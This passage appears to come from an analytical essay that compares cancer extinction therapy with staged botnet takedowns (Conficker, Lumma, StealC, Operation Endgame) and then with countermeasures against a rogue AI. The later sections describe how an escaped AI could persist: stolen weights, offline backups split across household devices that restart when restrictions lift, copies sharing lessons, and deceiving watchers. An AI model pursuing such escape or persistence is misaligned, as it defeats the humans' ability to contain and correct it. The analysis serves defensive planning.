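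Each day, a formula in the worm generated 250 new domains, which the infected machines tried to contact. The attackers had to register only one of them to send new instructions, so defenders had to block all 250 every day. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that run the domain system formed the Conficker Working Group to do this.

The defenders nearly succeeded, but twice in March small errors let the attackers reach part of the botnet and install a new version, Conficker C. It generated 50,000 domains a day instead of 250 and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The new version reached nearly a million computers, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*. SRI International, a research institute that analysed the worm, noted that defenders had no comparable way to block updates between machines.

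Conficker's creators could see which measure was hurting them and write a new version to get around it, whereas a tumour's resistant cells arise by chance, whatever drug the doctor is using. Each day of blocking that did not eliminate the botnet gave its creators time to write that new version.

The defenders still kept the botnet's owners from controlling most of it, and the owners eventually abandoned it. The machines stayed infected much longer. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* (2010) reports well over 6 million infected machines a year after April 2009, and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million after six years. These counts are rough, because researchers usually count internet addresses and one machine can appear under several.

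In the median country that Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a population halves about every 18 months, and a million machines would take roughly 30 years to fall to one. National centres that helped people clean their computers had no visible effect on the rate. The machines still infected also remained open to other attackers. About 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, according to The Register (2015). Police and companies had acted jointly against that botnet in 2014, but Asghari and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown.

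### Botnets without a centre

The Mozi malware, which appeared in 2019, infects routers, video recorders and other household devices. It has no central server to seize. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware, searches for vulnerable devices and sends the copy to them. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Many observers called this a complete takedown.

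Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the Mozi botnet for ten months in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*). Earlier studies found an average of about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. Nobody appears to be maintaining Mozi any more, but the remaining copies keep exploiting the same old flaws, and enough owners have not patched their devices that new infections replace the ones that disappear.

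Mozi resembles a biological population more than the other botnets here do, because it reproduces without its makers. The 2023 update also fits the role of the first strike in extinction therapy, since it must have removed many copies at once. The surviving copies could recover without any new trait if they found more vulnerable devices. A second strike might have patched those devices or blocked traffic between the copies while there were few of them, but many owners and internet providers would have had to cooperate.

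Investigators took longer to prepare against Sality, another botnet whose machines communicate directly with each other. At its peak, it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines. Europol, the EU's police agency, had supported the work since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the weeks before they acted. On 31 August 2026 they redirected the infected machines' traffic and cut off the operator's command channel, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). It is too early to say whether the operator will regain control. As with Conficker, isolating the machines did not remove the malware from them.

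### Operators who rebuilt

Lumma Stealer is malicious software that steals passwords and other data, and its developers rent it to other criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025. Later that month, Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, while the US Department of Justice seized the central command structure and disrupted the marketplaces that sold the software. European and Japanese agencies helped suspend servers in their regions. Together, these actions came close to striking every technical part of the business at once.

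The number of Trend Micro customer accounts that Lumma targeted dipped only slightly in May and was back to its usual level by July, according to Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025). Lumma's main developer claimed on a criminal forum that his server was in a country the police could not reach. He said they had instead broken in remotely and twice wiped its disks, including the backups. His team restored access and switched off the remote-management tool he blamed for the break-in. They also moved much of their infrastructure to Russian hosting companies, which may be less willing to help foreign police.

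That autumn, somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. According to a later Trend Micro report (2025), Lumma's activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to rival products, including StealC. This resembles competitive release in a tumour. Exposing its alleged members seems to have hurt Lumma more than seizing its domains had, though the two reports measure the damage differently. By the week of 20 October, activity was rising again.

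Emotet, another large botnet, took longer to return. Police seized its servers in January 2021, and in April they used the servers to delete the malware from infected machines, a step few takedowns attempt. In November, the operators of TrickBot, a separate botnet, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines they already controlled. Even after both strikes, Emotet's operators could still reach new machines through an ally's network.

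### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have carried out a planned series of strikes called Operation Endgame. The strikes mainly target the programs that criminals use to get into computers before stealing data or installing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
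| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, Trickbot and others | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest, over $200 million frozen |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | €41 million frozen |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None announced |

The 2024 figures come from Fortune (2024), and those for the latest round come from Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). The police agencies involved published most of the others.

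Investigators planned from the start to carry out further rounds, and they adjusted each one to how criminals had responded to the last. According to *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, on the operation's own website, the May 2025 round pursued groups that had re-emerged after the first. The head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police, the BKA, said in *Operation Endgame*, a BKA press release on the November 2025 round, that his agency had closely watched the reactions to its earlier strikes.

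The rounds also gave police information. They seized a customer database for a botnet called Smokeloader, and later used it to find and question some of the customers. Police can therefore use a first strike to identify targets they did not know about, while an oncologist learns nothing comparable from killing most of a tumour.

StealC is the clearest case of a repeated strike. Microsoft had linked StealC and Amadey, which criminals often use together, to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. In June, companies and police tried to disable every known command server for both. Microsoft cut criminals off from more than 18,000 victims' computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). IBM's *StealC you later* (2026), written by two of the companies that took part, predicted disruption,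 financial damage and a loss of customers.

StealC was running again within months. Its design may have helped, because each customer runs a separate control panel on their own server (ESET, 2026). Losing one server does not stop the others, and a customer can install a new panel elsewhere. German investigators found that much of the rebuilt network used a single hosting company, Virtualine. Authorities shut the company down in late October, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026). Between 9 and 11 November, they and their partners took down another 102 StealC servers.

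Just under five months separated the two main strikes. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures in the November action. The German cybercrime chief argued that anyone who rebuilds after a police operation leaves new leads. Such leads are an advantage of striking repeatedly, but getting them requires letting the criminals rebuild, and they can steal from new victims in the meantime.

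German authorities count 17 types of malware disabled since 2024, 47 arrest warrants and more than €270 million seized or frozen. These totals don't measure what police left in place, which a network's survival depends on. DanaBot, targeted in May 2025, had resurfaced by that November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

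### Removing an intruder all at once

Security teams dealing with a skilled intruder inside one organisation often do nearly the opposite. They first try to find every computer, account and hidden entry point the intruder controls, without revealing that they are looking. Then they cut off the intruder's access to all of them in one coordinated operation.

In *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in four other countries list several quick responses to an intrusion as common mistakes. If defenders block the intruder's servers too early, the intruder can easily switch to new ones, and the defenders lose sight of the activity. Resetting a few passwords does little against someone who has stolen others or can create new accounts. Cleaning a machine immediately can also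 destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

A removal can fail if the team misses even one foothold. If an intruder has ten independent ways back in and the team has a 90% chance of finding each, it will find all ten only 35% of the time. If more investigation raises the chance for each to 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. A partial removal makes it harder to find them all, because the intruder then knows which entry points the team has found and can add others of a different kind.

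Removing everything at once can be disruptive. After Russian hackers entered US government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, CISA published eviction guidance in 2021 with separate stages for preparation, removal and checking. It warned agencies that they would have to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. While the networks are disconnected, an intruder cannot use a forgotten entry point to reopen the ones the team is closing.

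The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2012 and replaced in 2025, warns that waiting is also dangerous. An intruder left in place can gain more access or attack other organisations, and the victim may be legally liable for allowing it. The guide advises teams to weigh the likely damage against the need to preserve evidence and keep services running. It also warns that containment can trigger harm, since a malicious program might regularly check that it can reach another machine and destroy data when the connection fails.

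Ransomware is the main exception to investigating patiently before acting, since an attacker may be minutes from locking every file. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* tells victims to isolate affected systems immediately. It also advises them to coordinate the isolation and communicate by telephone or another separate channel, because an attacker who realises what is happening may spread further or launch the ransomware early. A team that acts quickly should therefore still try to isolate all the affected systems at once.

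CISA's 2021 response playbook for federal agencies tells teams that find new activity after removing malicious software to contain it and return to the investigation. The playbook therefore provides for a second strike as a remedy for something the team missed, whereas extinction therapy plans one from the start because the first is expected to leave survivors.

### What the cases can say about sequence

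| Network | Size before | Afterwards | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Up to 15 million machines, by some estimates | Over 6 million in 2010, nearly 1 million after six years | Infected machines |
| Mozi | About 17,000 devices a day in 2022 | About 12,500 a day in 2025 | Devices that still spread it |
| Emotet | One of the largest botnets | Back after ten months | Operators, with access through TrickBot |
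| Lumma | 394,000 machines in two months | Usual targeting within about two months | Developers and customers |
| StealC | 140,000 machines in two weeks, with Amadey | Rebuilt within five months | Operators and customers |

Nobody in these cases tested a second strike at the nadir. Police hit StealC again after its operators had rebuilt, which corresponds to treating a cancer at relapse, and they relied mainly on seizing servers both times. StealC's return between the two strikes is therefore weak evidence about whether a different measure in July, while the operators were still looking for new hosting, would have eliminated it.

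Simultaneous takedowns have no better record than staged ones. The strike on Lumma hit domains, command servers and marketplaces together, and Lumma recovered faster than Emotet or StealC. Recovery seems to depend more on whether defenders reached everything needed to rebuild than on the order in which they struck. Lumma's developer was outside police reach, Emotet's operators had an ally, and Mozi's remaining copies had plenty of unpatched devices to infect. Each campaign left some of the population at no risk, a problem pest managers would recognise.

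Conficker is the best evidence that a long campaign can provoke a better defence. This doesn't mean the Working Group should have waited until it could remove every copy. The worm was spreading very quickly, and no one could clean millions of privately owned computers at once. Blocking domains for months probably prevented far more harm than Conficker C caused.

A handful of cases cannot settle whether staged or simultaneous takedowns work better. Defenders timed takedowns to suit court orders, available staff and what they knew, so the networks they struck repeatedly may have been the hardest to eliminate. Famous botnets that returned also attract more study than obscure ones that vanished after a single takedown. Many of the figures come from companies and agencies that took part in the takedowns, and the figures cover different things over different periods.

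Researchers could learn more from future rounds of Operation Endgame if investigators published weekly counts of infected machines and active servers for every target, before and after each strike. They could then compare the networks that police hit again within days with those they left for months. So far, the announcements mainly give totals for what police seized, froze or recovered, such as servers, domains, cryptocurrency and stolen logins.

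## Whether countermeasures against rogue AI should be sequenced

Nobody appears to have proposed using extinction therapy against rogue AI, or to have published a criticism of the idea. The nearest work, *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), uses relapse after chemotherapy as a warning for AI safeguards but does not draw a strategy from cancer treatment. A safeguard that removes most copies of an AI could leave the ones best able to survive it, and later copies could inherit whatever protected them.

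*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes acting in two stages, though its reasoning comes from emergency planning. Responders would first contain the AI by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on. This stage can succeed even if some copies survive, as long as they can no longer act freely. Responders would then eliminate what remained before restoring anything, because lifting containment too early would put them back where they started.

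### Chance and stored copies

A few running copies of a rogue AI could die out by chance, as a few cancer cells can. Suppose copying and shutdown happen at constant rates, and each copy starts two others, on average, before responders shut it down. The line descended from one copy then has a 50% chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance that every line dies out is about 1 in 1,000.

Stored weights remove most of this advantage. A cancer cannot regrow once its last cell dies, but anyone holding a model's weights can restart it after every failure. Ten restarts, each with a 50% chance of failing, would all fail only about once in 1,000 cases. If the developer has published the weights, the number of possible restarts has no practical limit.

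Chance could matter more just after an AI has stolen its own weights, while they exist in only one or two places outside the developer's control. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. Even then, a second strike would have to come before the AI made a backup.

### Whether AI populations have an Allee effect

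Laboratory studies of cancer cells more often find slow growth at low numbers than a threshold below which the population shrinks. Such a threshold might be more likely in AI populations. A model too large for one machine must run on several at once, and losing any of them can stop it. Copies that rent computers may share costs that stay the same when there are fewer copies, such as keeping one usable bank account open. Copies may also need each other's help to break into new machines.

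Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled this last possibility. In each interval, their population of N copies loses a fraction μ of its members and makes one joint attempt to obtain more computers. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds an average of κ new copies for each existing one. The expected change per interval is therefore

N × [κp(N) − μ],

and the population grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If the copies worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on how many there were. The population would grow or shrink at any size, with no threshold. When they pool their work, larger groups succeed more often:

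p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ copies that somebody has tested, and β measures how much extra members help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 copies succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group then lowers its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the population still has a threshold of about 463 copies, below which it shrinks. A population of 10,000 would gain 1.4 copies for each one it lost. If a first strike removed 99% of them, the remaining 100 would gain only 0.78 for each one lost, and the population would keep shrinking. Extinction therapy is supposed to work the same way in a tumour with a strong Allee effect.

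The threshold depends on continued pressure. If responders relaxed after the first strike and the loss rate halved, the copies would need to succeed only 10% of the time. The threshold would fall to 16, so the 100 survivors would grow in number. The threshold also falls as models improve, even at the original loss rate. If a group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would be about 90.

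Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. In the model, responders find the same fraction of copies at any population size, although a large population might be easier to notice. A threshold also affects only running copies, because weights on a disk do not need helpers.

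Different kinds of agents may also depend on each other. Cadotte gives the example of one lineage that supplies login details and another that supplies computing capacity. In a numerical version, each lineage shrinks by 25% per generation when alone. If both start with an abundance of 1 (which could stand for 1,000 copies), their total rises from 2 to about 128 in 15 generations, but if both start at 0.25 or less, they die away. Eliminating one lineage would therefore lead to the loss of the other, unless it learned to survive alone or found a new partner.

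### How survivors would become resistant

In cancer, the first drug helps mainly by killing the rare cells that could have resisted the second. AI copies made from the same weights vary much less than tumour cells, so a flaw that lets responders stop one copy may let them stop every copy they can reach. The copies that survive would often do so because of their circumstances, such as where they run and which credentials they hold.

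Some pairs of countermeasures could still complement each other as two drugs do. For example, freezing payments and cleaning hijacked machines would each remove copies that the other would miss. But that would be equally true if responders used both on the same day.

A copy can also change its circumstances much faster than a cell can acquire a mutation. A copy that loses its rented computer might move to a hijacked one within hours.

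Copies can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. Cadotte points out that a successor can inherit instructions and working notes as well as weights. A lesson from the first strike could therefore reach both existing copies and later ones.

An offline backup is the closest equivalent to full cross-resistance, because freezing accounts, patching software and shutting down the network all leave it intact. Patil and colleagues assume that no cell resists both drugs at the start of treatment, since a cure would otherwise be highly improbable. That assumption suits a small tumour better than an AI that has had time to make backups.

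Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might prepare for containment. It could split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggested that governments were lifting restrictions, the program would reassemble and restart the AI. The AI might then run very slowly, but it could start with knowledge of why the earlier attempt had failed.

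An offline copy does nothing until a person or a program starts it, whereas doubly resistant cells multiply during treatment with either drug. Offline copies are less dangerous in this respect, because there may be time to find them, though responders may never know whether any exist.

### The case for striking in sequence

Responders have limited staff, and a first strike lets them concentrate on fewer targets. A thousand investigators facing 10,000 copies of a rogue AI would have ten copies each. If an automated measure first removed 99% of the copies, there would be ten investigators for each remaining copy. This helps if investigators would otherwise miss copies for lack of time, but it achieves little if a machine's owner refuses to cooperate or nobody knows the machine exists.

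A first strike can also reduce how long responders need to use very harmful measures, such as disconnecting a network. Suppose they can clear 500 machines a day and must keep the network disconnected until they finish. If a first strike cut the number of machines to clear from 10,000 to 100, the outage would last about five hours instead of 20 days. A hospital or bank might cope with the shorter outage.

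Survivors may also reveal themselves, because those that lose their computers or accounts have to look for new ones and may ask other copies for help. Responders could watch a known copy to find the rest, as the Galápagos rangers did with Judas goats. But a copy that knows it is being watched could stay silent or send responders to the wrong machines.

Some countermeasures also interfere with each other, as some drugs do. Shutting down a network, for example, would hinder remote searches and patching. This interference is a better reason to sequence countermeasures than any supposed fragility of small AI populations. Responders could revoke credentials and patch machines while the network was running, then disconnect the machines they could not clean.

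### The case for striking at once

After a first strike, the survivors also know that responders have found them, and they can often work out how. During a gap between strikes, they can make backups, move to other machines and multiply. Conficker's creators released a version that was much harder to block while defenders were still trying to contain the old one.

The post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players had an unusually clear warning. They agreed internationally to shut down the AI and unplugged the servers, but took several months to secure everything. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most players concluded that they had lost. The exercise shows how a slow shutdown might fail, but not how likely that is, because the outcome depended on the players' assumptions about what a superintelligent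 AI could do.

Gradual escalation may be riskier still. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to a hostile AI by first increasing monitoring and isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks and data centres, and finally cutting power and industrial production. Each step would require higher authority and remain in force until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

This order limits harm to the public, but it is the reverse of extinction therapy, which begins with the most effective treatment. In Dabi and colleagues' simulations, a weaker first drug gave resistant cells more time to multiply. A mild first measure could similarly give an AI practice. Gruetzemacher reserves the ladder mainly for systems that work against their controllers. When AI systems accidentally set one another off in a runaway loop, nothing in the loop is trying to learn from the interruption. For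 accidents like this, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers that act at once.

### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented to show how these arguments trade off. Nobody knows what share of a rogue population would survive a real countermeasure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency shutdown systems, but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop an AI designed to evade them.

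Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a rogue AI, and each has a 1% chance of surviving each of two measures, independently. If responders use both at once, the expected number of survivors is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The chance that none survive is about e^(−1), or 37%. Using the measures one after the other gives the same result if nothing changes in between.

Suppose the first measure leaves 100 copies, and a concentrated search reduces each copy's chance of surviving the second from 1% to 0.1%. The expected number of survivors falls from 1 to 0.1. But if 5% of the copies become immune between the two measures, about five will survive.

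| Plan | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures at once | 1 | 37% |
| In sequence, with nothing changed | 1 | 37% |
| In sequence, with a concentrated search | 0.1 | 90% |
| The same, with 5% becoming immune in the gap | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| Any of these plans, plus ten offline copies immune to both measures | More than 10 | 0% |

Using the countermeasures in sequence beats using them simultaneously only if fewer than about 0.9% of the survivors of the first strike become immune. With 100 survivors, that is less than one copy on average. Tumour cells mutating at the rate in Patil and colleagues' model would take almost ten years to reach 0.9%, but AI copies might reach it within hours.

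Regrowth makes the requirement stricter. Let *s* be the share of copies that survive the second measure when responders use it immediately, and s′ the share that survive it after a concentrated search. If the remaining copies multiply by a factor *G* during the gap, and a share *x* of them are immune by the end, the sequence leaves fewer survivors on average when

G × [x + (1 − x)s′] < s.

With s at 1% and s′ at 0.1%, the limits are:

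| Growth during the gap | Largest share that can become immune |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Twofold | 0.4% |
| Fivefold | 0.1% |
| Tenfold | 0% |

If each copy started another every three days and responders removed none in the meantime, the population would grow tenfold in about ten days. By then the sequence would have lost its whole advantage, even if no copy had learned anything.

If surviving copies share their discoveries, more of them survive when the second measure fails. Suppose each of the 100 survivors has a 1% chance of finding a way past the second measure. Without sharing, about one copy becomes immune on average. With sharing, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy finds a way and all 100 become immune. The chance of eliminating every copy is about 33% in both cases, but sharing raises the expected number of survivors from about 1 to 63.

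The 0.9% limit assumes that copies become immune independently of one another, which may be wrong if they are identical. Perhaps the second measure has a flaw that they would all find, or no flaw that any of them could find. If there is a 5% chance that all of them become immune and a 95% chance that none do, using the measures in sequence still eliminates the population 86% of the time. Using them simultaneously would be more likely to eliminate the population only if the probability of such a flaw exceeded 59%. So responders would need to know whether a measure has a flaw that the AI could find, as well as how quickly the AI learns.

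### Keeping the first measure in force

Some versions of extinction therapy stop the first drug when the second begins. Cadotte's work gives a reason not to do this with AI. Imagine copies of two types, and two rules that responders could impose. Under rule A, each type-2 copy is replaced by two type-1 copies, and type-1 copies leave no successors. Rule B has the opposite effect, so type-1 copies are each replaced by two of type 2, and type-2 copies leave none. Starting with 100 copies of type 2, the totals are:

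| Generation | Rule A throughout | Rule B throughout | A and B in alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

Either rule alone eliminates the population within two generations, but alternating them doubles it every generation, because each switch comes just as the copies have moved to where the new rule lets them multiply. The example is extreme, but the population still grows in a milder version where every type can produce some copies of both types under either rule. For one such pair of rules, Cadotte proves that the population dies away if responders keep each rule for at least two generations before switching.

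Overlapping the countermeasures offers more protection than waiting. If both rules applied together, and each still blocked everything it blocks alone, no copy in the table could leave a successor. Responders can often arrange this easily, because they can leave flaws patched and credentials revoked. A network shutdown would be harder to maintain, because it harms the public for as long as it lasts.

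Continuing the first measure would also limit regrowth during the gap, and cutting communication between copies would make it harder for them to share discoveries. Gruetzemacher's two stages suit AI better in this respect than a direct copy of the cancer strategy would, because containment holds the survivors in place while responders look for them.

### Hybrid plans

Responders could start with several compatible measures together and prepare a different one for any rogue AIs that survive, rather than using everything at once or one measure at a time. Doctors could likewise use a combination of drugs for the first strike.

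The illustration can include a third measure. If responders used it immediately, 1% of copies would survive it; if they used it after a concentrated search, 0.1% would. As before, 5% of the survivors become immune to the next measure during any gap.

| Plan | Expected survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two at once, then the third | 0.05 | 95% |
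| One at a time | 0.26 | 77% |

Using all three at once still gives the best chance of leaving no copies, because 5% is well above the 0.9% limit. But holding one back reduces that chance much less than it did with two measures, since on average only one copy is left to learn from the first strike. If no copy adapted during the gap, the hybrid would have a 99.9% chance of leaving none, which is better than using all three at once.

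A measure is worth holding back if it is too harmful to use against the whole population, if it would interfere with the others, or if it needs information that only the first strike can provide. Gruetzemacher would save two of Vermeer's suggestions for the second stage: an AI that hunts down rogue copies, and "digital vermin", programs that spread quickly and compete with the rogue AI for computing resources. Neither can cut off an AI's hardware immediately, so Gruetzemacher sees them as more useful for eliminating survivors once containment is in place. Both remain hypothetical, and a hunting AI might need as much freedom to act as its target.

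Preparation has to come before the first strike, because every day that officials spend afterward seeking legal authority or negotiating with another country delays the second. Vermeer also calls for planning and coordination before a crisis, because a single country acting at short notice would probably not do enough. The measure should also be kept secret, since survivors cannot easily prepare for something they do not know about. But secrecy is hard to combine with international planning and with testing the measure beforehand.

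Responders would also have to decide whether to launch the follow-up when they could no longer see any copies. In the illustration, the first two measures eliminate the whole population 37% of the time, which would make a third unnecessary. Waiting for copies to reappear would avoid taking an unnecessary measure but give any survivors more time. Doctors face the same dilemma when a patient's scans are clear. One compromise is to run a targeted search on a fixed date, which could do little harm even if it found nothing, and keep the most disruptive measure for confirmed survivors.

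None of these plans eliminates an offline copy. Gruetzemacher suggests that replacing all network and computing equipment could give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. Even new equipment would not help if someone later connected an old disk containing the weights.

Responders might then have to control the population instead of eliminating it. By Cadotte's calculations, if each running copy leaves an average of *b* successors, and *b* is below 1, each restart from storage produces an expected total of 1/(1 − *b*) copies, including the first, before its line dies out. That total is two copies when *b* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. With repeated restarts, responders would need to keep *b* low for as long as the stored weights might exist.
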